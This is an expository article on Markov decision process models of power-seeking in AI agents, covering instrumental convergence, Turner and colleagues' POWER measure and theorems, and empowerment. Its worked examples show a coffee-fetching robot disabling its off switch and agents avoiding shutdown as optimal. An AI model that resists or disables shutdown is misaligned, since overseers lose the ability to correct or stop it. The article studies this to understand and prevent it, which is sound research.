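# Markov decision processes and partially observable MDPs as models of power-seeking in artificial agents

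## Background: the question and the two models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in pursuit of a reward. At each step, the agent sees the current state of its surroundings and picks an action, which leads, sometimes partly by chance, to the next state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) differs only in that the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. Both models are standard in planning and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. AI safety researchers also use them to study power-seeking, asking whether agents with very different goals would still tend to avoid shutdown, keep their options open and gain control over what happens next.

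### The claim and the objection to it

The claim began as an informal argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them, even if their goals are harmless. His example is a robot built to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so being switched off scores very badly by its own standard and it will act to prevent that. The argument assumes only that the system picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, not that it fears death. He argued that such a system will also seek space, time, free energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal.

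In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) formulated this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources, but qualified each one. A software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, an agent with reliable expert advice has less use for intelligence of its own, and a latecomer may find that rivals already hold all the valuable resources. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody says people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most people file them.

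That worry about human psychology is also the main objection to this line of thought. In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, that people conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. A long public argument followed on Facebook, and a transcript is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

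Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered with a toy MDP. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though the model includes no emotion. LeCun replied that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective and a way to add more later, and that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal. He argued that humans might retaliate, and that a robot strong enough not to worry about retaliation would have endless gentler ways to stay on. He guessed that killing humans is almost never the best strategy. Russell replied that switching off the human was optimal in the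 MDP as he had defined it.

Russell, LeCun and Zador were arguing about different things. Russell had a theorem about one model, LeCun was predicting what engineers would build, and Zador was guessing how often agents would seek power. Alexander Turner, who later developed the mathematics, made a similar complaint in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He wrote that the participants should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective. Debating that probability requires an explicit model.

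### A Markov decision process, worked through

This example adapts Russell's robot, with invented numbers and a milder button that disables the off switch but leaves the human alone. The model has four states. The robot is on in both Ready and Secured, but the off switch works only in Ready. Delivered means the coffee has arrived, and Off means someone has shut the robot down. Both are terminal states, which the robot cannot leave. The robot has two actions, Fetch and Block, with the following transitions.

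| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Fetch | Delivered with probability 0.9, Off with probability 0.1 |
| Ready | Block | Secured |
| Secured | Fetch | Delivered |
| Secured | Block | Secured |
| Delivered or Off | either | no change |

The model is named after the table's Markov property, which means the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

A reward function R assigns a number to each state. For the coffee goal, let Delivered pay 1 at every step and the other states 0. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, fixes how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's, so a reward t steps away counts γ to the power t. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, here one action for each state. Its value from a starting state s is the expected discounted total

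$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots\right], \quad s_0=s.$$

The optimal value is the largest that any policy attains, and a policy that attains it is optimal.

From Ready, fetching at once brings the coffee one step later with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.9γ/(1−γ). Blocking first guarantees the coffee but delays it by another step, so it is worth γ²/(1−γ). Blocking is better exactly when γ is above 0.9. Fetching is worth 17.1 and blocking 18.05 at γ = 0.95, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 at γ = 0.8.

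So Russell's "however small" holds only if pressing the button takes no time or the agent does not discount. If pressing it takes a step and the agent discounts, the chance of shutdown must exceed 1−γ for the agent to press it. This correction is small, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more farsighted.

The model can represent the objections from the thread. Zador's retaliation changes the transitions. If Block leads to Off with probability 0.2, the value of Block falls to 0.8γ²/(1−γ), and fetching at once is better at every discount rate. LeCun's safeguard changes the reward function by adding a penalty for entering Secured. A penalty above 1 is enough to deter blocking at γ = 0.95, but it must exceed 9 at γ = 0.99 because the robot gives future coffee more weight. The toy model also makes the safeguard look more effective than it is, since there is only one way to evade shutdown and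 the designer knows what it is. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, doubted that anyone could list all the caveats for a real system.

Not every goal favours blocking. If Off gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the optimal policy is to fetch at once, since that is the only route to Off. But we can hold the table of transitions fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions favour each action. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from this table in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They call it a rewardless MDP, which specifies the states, actions and transitions but leaves the goal open.

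### Hiding part of the state

The robot in the example knows everything about its situation except how random events will turn out. We can turn the example into a POMDP by splitting Ready into two states. In Watched, the human is standing by the switch, and a robot that fetches has a 0.2 chance of ending up in Off. In Unwatched, the human has left, and fetching always succeeds. The robot cannot see which of these states it is in, but at startup, before it can act, a microphone gives a reading of either footsteps or silence, which is right 85 percent of the time.

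Two components are new here: a set of possible observations, and an observation model O that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a belief state b, its probability distribution over the hidden states. MIT's *Partially observable MDPs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for revising it after action a and observation o:

$$b'(s')=\frac{1}{\eta}\,O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

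T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum applies these probabilities to the old belief, O weights each possible new state by how likely the observation is in that state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 and the microphone reports footsteps. The human does not move during start-up, so the sum leaves the old belief unchanged. The weight for Watched is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, and the weight for Unwatched is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing the first by their total, 0.5, gives a belief in Watched of 0.85. A second report of footsteps raises it to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. If the second report is silence, the belief returns to 0.5.

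The update can change what the robot should do, even though the robot's goal and the human's whereabouts stay the same. With a 50/50 belief, the chance of shutdown is 0.1, as before, and blocking is better at γ = 0.95. After a single report of silence, the belief in Watched falls to 0.15 and the chance of shutdown to 0.03. Fetching is then worth 18.43, against 18.05 for blocking.

A policy for a POMDP therefore maps beliefs to actions. It doesn't need the rest of the history, because the belief state contains everything in past actions and observations that bears on the future. But in the worst case, the computation needed to find an exactly optimal policy grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps planned.

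Partial observability also gives the agent a reason to give up some reward for information. The 85 percent figure comes from a problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and listening for a roar gives −1. If the agent thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one immediately has an expected reward of −45. With three steps to plan over and no discounting, the best policy is to listen twice and open a door only if both roars came from the same side, for an expected total reward of 2.72.

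LeCun's remark that self-preservation ends when the coffee arrives is true in the MDP, because the robot sees that it is in Delivered and nothing it does after that matters. Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Unless it is certain that it has succeeded, it can keep checking its count and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as it has nothing better to do. Each check adds less than the one before, so even a slight penalty for checking would eventually stop it. Without such a penalty, a modest goal stops generating instrumental reasons only if the agent can tell that it has reached the goal.

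### An earlier model with resources built in

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proved theorems about Omohundro's claim before Turner and his co-authors did, using a different kind of model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Actions may consume resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores given to each region's final state, and the agent carries out a feasible plan with the highest utility.

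Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that its score there is the same whatever happens. Humans might live there. Suppose also that the agent can extract resources from the region, recover any resources it spends doing so, and use the gain to reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could with no additional resources. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This also holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided that the gain in its score elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its score.

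The worked example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It scores points for bits set to 1, weighted by region. If it gives a region no weight, then for almost any starting arrangement it burns all the bits there or all but one. If it gives the region weight, it sets bits to 1 or burns them and leaves at most one at 0. The region changes in either case, which counts against the suggestion that a powerful system with other interests would leave people alone, though only for an agent that maximises without limit and knows what its actions will do.

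Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that their theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. This is understandable, because their setup assumes much of the conclusion. Extra resources can only widen the choice of actions, so they never do harm, and the modeller decides in advance what counts as a resource and which actions it makes available. The setup also handles shutdown poorly. The agent stands outside its universe and has no body in it to protect, so its death can be represented only by an ad hoc rule that takes away its effective actions. These are reasons to want a model without built-in resources. The MDP of Turner and colleagues has only states and transitions, so anything that works like a resource must appear as a difference in what the agent can bring about from different states.

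### The order of an analysis

With the transitions written down and the goal left open, the work proceeds in roughly this order:

1. Measure how much power each state gives the agent, as an average over many reward functions.
2. Count the reward functions that favour the action keeping more options open.
3. Change the modelling choices, above all what counts as a state and what the reward depends on, and see which results survive.
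4. Hide part of the state, so that the agent has to plan from beliefs.
5. Add a human overseer, who may see things that the agent does not, and the other way round.
6. Replace the optimal agent with one that training has produced. LeCun raised this in the thread: AI systems of 2019, he said, were optimised in advance and then ran with no regard to the objective.
7. Compare the result with a deployed system and judge whether the model describes it.

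## Measuring how much power a state gives

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In this sense, money is power because it helps with many goals, and a person in restraints has little power because most goals have become harder to pursue. Measuring how much power a state gives in an MDP requires a list of what the agent could make happen from that state and a way to score the list without knowing the agent's goal.

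### Visit distributions

The list consists of visit distributions. A visit distribution has one entry per state, the discounted expected number of visits to that state when the agent starts in s and follows policy π:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the state at step t and a 0 for every other state. The coffee robot has three visit distributions from Ready.

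| Policy | Ready | Secured | Delivered | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch at once | 1 | 0 | 0.9γ/(1−γ) | 0.1γ/(1−γ) |
| Block, then fetch | 1 | γ | γ²/(1−γ) | 0 |
| Block for ever | 1 | γ/(1−γ) | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95. A policy can only divide this total among the states.

A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by that state's reward. The coffee goal rewards only Delivered, so that column gives the values calculated earlier. A different reward function can change which row is best, but it doesn't change the entries. Off and Delivered have one row each because the agent stays there under every policy.

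Some visit distributions can be ignored when calculating optimal value because they are never strictly better than all the others, whatever the rewards. Turner and colleagues call these distributions dominated. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them, going back and forth forever is dominated, because either staying put or moving once and then staying will always do at least as well.

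### From average value to POWER

The first attempt at a measure is the average optimal value. Draw a reward function R from some distribution D, find the best value the agent could get from s, and average over the draws:

$$V^*_{D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

The agent picks the best row separately for each reward function, and the values are averaged afterwards. This order matters because if the agent had to commit to a row before learning its goal, and every state's reward came independently from the same distribution, all rows would have the same expected value and extra options would add no value.

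This average has two defects. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does, so Turner and colleagues subtract R(s). It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, simply because the discounted number of steps does. With the present step gone, γ/(1−γ) discounted steps remain, and dividing by that number gives a reward per step. The result is POWER, which they write in capitals:

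$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

POWER is the reward per future step that a perfect planner could obtain, averaged over goals. Nearer steps count more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and it converges as γ approaches 1.

### Three states worked out

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states in a small deterministic MDP. In Terminal, the agent can only stay. In Left, it can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but it must then come straight back. Right also has a neighbour, where the agent can stay indefinitely. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1.

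A single draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. The chance that both fall below x is x², so the larger one has density 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1.

From Terminal, every future step pays R(Terminal), so POWER is 1/2.

From Right, the agent can spend every future step in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. POWER at Right is therefore the average of the higher reward, which is 2/3.

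Left takes a little more work. Let a be the reward in Left and b the reward next door. If a is at least b, the agent stays and gets a per step. If b is larger, it alternates and collects b, a, b, a and so on from the next step. The discounted sum is γ(b + γa)/(1−γ²), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives (b + γa)/(1+γ). One formula covers both cases, (max(a, b) + γa)/(1+γ), and averaging it gives

$$\mathrm{POWER}(\text{Left},\gamma)=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

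| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.95 | POWER, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1.00 | 0.500 | 10.00 | 0.500 |
| Left | 1.11 | 0.611 | 11.62 | 0.585 |
| Right | 1.17 | 0.667 | 13.17 | 0.667 |

The uncorrected value of Terminal rises tenfold between the two discount rates, although the agent can do nothing there at either rate, while its POWER stays at 1/2. Left loses POWER as the agent becomes more farsighted, because a short-sighted agent cares mostly about the next step, when it can be in the neighboring state, while a farsighted agent also cares about having to return afterward.

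Two general bounds help in interpreting these values. First, no state's POWER exceeds the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward in the model. With uniform rewards and n states, this bound is n/(n+1), or 4/5 for the coffee robot's four states. Second, if the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ when rewards range from 0 to 1, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a farsighted agent, large differences in POWER between neighbouring states therefore come from moves it cannot immediately undo, such as shutdown.

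### Power-seeking as a comparison

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between actions, with no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking. In a given state, one action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high after the first action as after the second.

For the coffee robot with uniform rewards, Secured has POWER 2/3, because the robot can stay there or move permanently to Delivered. Delivered and Off each have POWER 1/2. The expected POWER is therefore 1/2 after Fetch and 2/3 after Block, so Block seeks more POWER at every discount rate. For the coffee goal, however, blocking is optimal only at high discount rates. With the 0.2 chance of retaliation, blocking is never optimal for that goal, but the expected POWER after Block is still 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.63, so Block remains the power-seeking action.

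The gap also appears with goals other than coffee. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend a step upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade would add to their power, but for most destinations they would do better to go at once. Turner and colleagues prove that a gain in POWER does not predict what an optimal agent will do, using an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3.

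### Empowerment

Empowerment, an older measure, needs no rewards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a stand-in for biological fitness that an organism could pursue without working out its chances of survival. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) start from the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

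$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1};A_t).$$

The mutual information I is the average number of bits that the later sensor reading S provides about the action A. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the action at random, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. In the n-step version, A is a sequence of n actions fixed in advance, and S is the reading after the last one. If the world is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. The coffee robot has 1 bit of empowerment in Secured and 0 in Off, and Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death.

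The two measures can differ even in the three-state example. After any number of steps, an agent that started in Left can be in Left or the state next to it, and an agent that started in Right also has two possible positions, so both states have an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon. POWER is lower for Left because the agent can't stay in the state next to it.

Turner and colleagues describe two further disagreements:

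- In one environment, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it has no limit at long horizons. POWER does have a limit as γ approaches 1.
- In another pair of environments, the agent passes through an intermediate state and then reaches a later one. The number of reachable states is the same in both at every horizon, so empowerment is equal. But only in the second environment can the agent choose the later state independently of the intermediate one. If one intermediate state and one later state each pay 1, it can collect both rewards there, while in the first environment it has to give one up. POWER is higher in the second.

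Both problems come from looking only at the endpoint. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might avoid them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses such a version, which also lets the person being scored react to events along the way, and finds a deeper problem.

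In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In the first case, the person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals but can't reach any of the goals. Each step has eight possible results, counting no flip, so there are 8³ = 512 trajectories and empowerment is 9 bits. In the second case, the switches do nothing, but the person can reach any goal with certainty. There are 13 trajectories, one for each goal and arrival time plus one for doing nothing, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits, which is much lower than in the first case even though the person can now reach their goals.

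Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it with a measure based on goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out C, how capable a person would be of attaining each goal if they pursued it, and derive a way of combining the results from axioms. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, power is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}.$$

The axioms require the exponent ζ to be above 1, so the measure favors reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals that are each attainable with probability 0.5 score −1, while one certain goal and one impossible goal score 0. A plain average gives 0.5 in both cases. POWER averages over goals, so it has no such preference. Heitzig and Potham had already reported in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) that, for ζ above 1, their measure is an upper bound on a modified form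 of empowerment.

The choice of measure can matter outside contrived examples too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions, five outcomes and a single step. The rank correlation within an environment between empowerment and a score that rises with goal attainment averaged 0.58, where 1 means the same order. A third score measured how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from the outcome. Its top-ranked state matched that of empowerment in 58 percent of environments and that of the attainment score in 42 percent. This was a favourable test, because every outcome was also a possible goal and no useless switches inflated empowerment.

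Turner wrote in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that his formalism "seems better" than empowerment. That seems right for an agent with goals in an MDP. The switches show why a measure of power has to take goals into account, but someone then has to choose those goals.

### The choice of reward distribution

POWER depends on the distribution D. Suppose D contains only the goal of being shut down, with a reward of 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere. Off then has the maximum POWER of 1, Secured has 0, and Fetch becomes the power-seeking action.

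A much less extreme distribution is enough to change the ranking. If that shutdown-only goal has weight p and the uniform distribution has the rest, Off has POWER p + (1−p)/2 and Secured has (1−p) × 2/3. These are equal at p = 1/7, so when the shutdown-only goal has more than a seventh of the weight, being off counts as more powerful than having disabled the switch.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises this objection, citing critics who think the theorems' results depend mainly on the choice of distribution. It also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. A state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing. Subtracting R(s) does not fix this, because it removes the unearned reward for the present step only. If Off gave a reward drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1 under every goal, its POWER would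 be 0.9, well above the 2/3 of a state with a real choice. Drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution avoids this distortion, because every state then has the same expected reward. Even then, a state with no choices has a POWER of 1/2 rather than 0, so a POWER of 2/3 does not mean that the agent controls two thirds of what happens.

One response is to compare positions without averaging over goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from a definition by inclusion. One position confers at least as much power as another if the agent can bring about from the first every lottery, or probability distribution over outcomes, that it can bring about from the second. This definition leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Suppose an outcome is the state in which the coffee robot ends up. Secured then confers more power than Delivered,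 because from Secured the robot can either reach Delivered or stay where it is. But the definition does not rank Secured against Off, the comparison that made people worry about shutdown, because the robot can bring about being off from Off but not from Secured.

Turner and colleagues keep the average but permute which state gets which reward, so that the analysis doesn't depend on one reward distribution.

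### What POWER leaves out

POWER assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every goal. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that has an astronomical number of actions. From one state, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. From a second state, one action leads to one terminal state, another action leads to a second, and all the remaining actions lead to a third. With uniform rewards and γ at 1, the second state has a POWER of 3/4 and the first has 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice the second state offers it only one outcome and a score of 1/2.

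To fix this, they replace the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. At the start of this model, before the choice between those two states, an agent acting at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the five terminal states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. An agent can therefore gain this kind of power by learning alone. But the modeller now has to specify what the agent knows.

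The formula for POWER has no separate term for money or influence. A bank balance counts only if the modeller includes it in the state and lets it change what the agent can reach. Even then, POWER measures wealth poorly. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ near 1, a state from which the agent can settle in any of n states has a POWER of n/(n+1). Going from one option to two adds 0.17, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 0.0005. Empowerment rises by 1 bit in both cases. A small difference in POWER can therefore reflect a very large difference in resources, and the size of the number is a poor guide to how worried to be.

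Other people appear in the model only as part of the transitions. An agent that wins someone's help and an agent that coerces them have the same POWER if the same states become reachable. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power from others. Gaining power need not take it from others. The host of AXRP gave Turner the example of someone who invents the computer and sells copies, which lets both the inventor and the buyers do more than before.

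## Testing whether most goals favour keeping options open

A small version of Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, shows how the counting works. A ghost is immediately to the player's left. Going left ends the game in death, and going right leaves two other endings open, one with a cherry and one with an apple. Suppose only the ending matters, and a goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in some order. There are six possible assignments.

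| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six variants favour survival, though none of them places any value on being alive as such. The count is the same for any three distinct numbers, because each ending gets the highest value in two variants and only one ending is a death.

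### Orbits and "for most"

Turner and colleagues turn this into a general method. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all variants produced by permuting its rewards among the states. One option is better than another "for most" goals if, within every orbit, at least as many variants strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. They compare this to a vote in which indifferent variants abstain.

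The definition is weaker than the word "most" suggests, because a tie satisfies it. Turner and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the reverse claim fails, meaning that strictly more reward functions favour the better option than the alternative in at least one orbit. But the definition must hold for every orbit, so starting from an unusual reward function doesn't produce an exception.

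POWER depends on the reward distribution, but it helps that reward distributions have orbits too. If the coffee robot's only possible goal is to be shut down, permuting the rewards gives four distributions, each with the single reward in a different state. Secured has more POWER than Off when the reward is in Secured or Delivered, and the two are equal when it is in Ready. Off has more only when the reward is in Off, as in the original distribution. Secured therefore has more POWER in two of the orbit's distributions, and Off in one.

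Turner and colleagues prove in general that if the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate. One set of options contains a copy of another if there is a way to swap pairs of states, leaving the rest alone, that turns every visit distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set. For example, from Off the robot can only stay in Off. Swapping Off with Secured turns this into staying in Secured, which is one of the robot's two options there.

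The proof pairs each variant of the reward function that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set. Suppose a reward function makes the best option in the smaller set strictly better than anything in the larger set. After the swap, the larger set contains an option worth as much as that best option was, and nothing in the smaller set is worth more than the best of the larger set was before, so the preference reverses. Two different reward functions remain different after the same swap, so each variant that favours the smaller set is paired with a different variant that favours the larger one. At least as many variants therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

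Two comparisons that each hold for most distributions may not both hold at once for most distributions. In the three-state example from the previous section, Left has at least as much POWER as Terminal for most distributions, and Right has at least as much as Left for most distributions. It doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order, since the two majorities may not consist of the same variants.

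### Proposition 6.9: any discount rate, but exact timing

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues compares two actions at the same state. It has three conditions:

- The visit distributions available after the first action contain a copy of those available after the second.
- For the conclusion about optimal behaviour, the agent can reach the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of them, or an action with identical transitions.
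- For the conclusion about POWER, the agent can't return to its present state after the second action.

At any discount rate, the first action is then optimal for most goals and leads to at least as much expected POWER for most distributions. The proof uses the same swap. The condition on routes ensures that no third action benefits from the states that the swap rearranges.

Applying the result to Pac-Man requires making the timing explicit. Suppose going left leads from Start to Death, and going right leads to a Corridor, from which the player can go on to Cherry or Apple. Death, Cherry and Apple are terminal. If the player can also stand still in the Corridor, swapping Death with Corridor turns "die and stay dead" into "enter the Corridor and stay there". All the conditions then hold, so going right is optimal for most goals at every discount rate.

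If the player can't stand still, there is no copy, because Death lasts from the next step onwards but the fruit comes a step later, and swapping states can't change when the agent arrives. The tendency can then reverse. At γ = 0.5, going left to Death is better when its reward is above the average of the reward in Corridor and the better of the two fruit rewards. If the five states get the rewards 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0 in every possible order, dying is better in 70 of the 120 variants. If the player may stand still, the split is 60 to 60, which is the worst result for survival that the proposition allows.

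This makes the proposition hard to use outside small examples. Turner and colleagues describe its symmetries as hard to satisfy, though they suggest that the proposition explains why optimal robots would tend not to immediately break a vase in a room. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later, so waiting keeps more options open. But swapping "intact" with "broken" turns every goal of keeping the vase into a goal of breaking it, so goals that favour preserving the vase in the end are not a majority.

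### Theorem 6.13 and corollary 6.14: only the destination counts

The timing problem disappears at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards received before it settles into its long-run behaviour don't matter. The relevant list is now much shorter and contains recurrent state distributions, each of which gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state under some policy. Settling in one state for good gives that state a share of 1, and alternating between two states gives each a half.

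Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, both available from the agent's current state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither set may share states with any remaining outcome that is strictly best for some goal. For most goals, an agent that maximises average reward is then at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The proof again swaps states to reverse the preference. The remaining outcomes involve none of the swapped states, so their values stay the same, and an outcome that was best overall before the swap has a counterpart that is best overall afterwards.

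In the version of Pac-Man where he cannot stand still, the long-run outcomes are Death, Cherry and Apple. Swapping Death with Cherry gives the copy the theorem requires, and there are no other outcomes to account for, so the theorem applies even though the fruit takes longer to reach. The opening table gives the count for this case.

The theorem is about where the agent ends up. A result about its next action requires a fork, where two actions lead to sets of outcomes with no states in common. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set is optimal for most goals and also tends to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

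Corollary 6.14 compares staying forever in one state with ending up anywhere else. If the agent can also stay forever in at least one other state, then for most goals, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in the first state. If there is a third such state, the reverse does not hold. The agent must be able to reach and stay in each of these states with certainty.

The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, and by itself has little to do with survival. For a robot that could idle forever at the centre of a room, it implies only that the robot will tend not to settle there. The robot may still cross that spot. But an agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so if it tends not to end up there, it must also tend not to enter it.

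Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with its usual rules but not its usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. Going left leads to one such state, while going elsewhere leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most goals favour not going left. The result covers only this death. A player that avoids it may still choose to die later, if its goal ranks a later terminal state highest.

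The result also depends on there being no penalty for delay. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an earlier post on this work, quotes the consequence that if an agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent this, prevention is optimal for the same share of goals however complex the preventive action is. The coffee robot had to weigh the chance of shutdown against a lost step, but at γ = 1 a lost step carries no penalty. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, Turner and colleagues can extend the result about seeking POWER to discount rates slightly below 1. They leave the corresponding extension for optimal behaviour to future work.

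### From one copy to n

In the example with two endings and one death, goals favoured survival two to one. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* shows more generally that if the symmetry occurs twice, the agent is at least twice as likely to keep its options open as to close them off.

The same reasoning works for any number of copies. Suppose the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, with no states in common, and each copy can be swapped with the smaller set without changing the other copies. Each of these n swaps turns a variant that strictly favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. The n resulting variants are all different, because a different copy is best in each. Variants reached from different starting points are also different. If they come from different swaps, a different copy is best in each, and if they come from the same swap, they differ because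 a swap never turns two reward functions into the same one. At least n variants therefore favour the larger set for each one that strictly favours the smaller, so the smaller set's share of any orbit is at most 1/(n+1).

If a thousand other endings replace the cherry and the apple, dying is strictly best for at most one variant in 1,001. This is weaker evidence for survival than it seems, because the number of endings depends on how finely the modeller divides them. A model that records every uneaten dot in the maze has thousands of endings, while one that records only the fruit has two.

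### Where the tendency fails

At γ = 0, only the next state's reward affects which action is optimal. If transitions are deterministic and every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each available next state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Entering the Corridor and dying are then equally likely to be optimal, however many states lie beyond the Corridor, so Proposition 6.9 still holds, but with equality.

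Randomness can also break the symmetry. If the coffee robot fetches at once, it has a 90% chance of ending in Delivered and a 10% chance of ending in Off, but if it blocks, it can settle in Delivered or Secured for certain. Swapping states can't turn those odds into a certainty, so theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply to Off either, because no policy reaches Off for certain. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet. Even Pac-Man stops meeting it if the ghosts move at random and the final state includes their positions, because a surviving player can't guarantee any particular ending.

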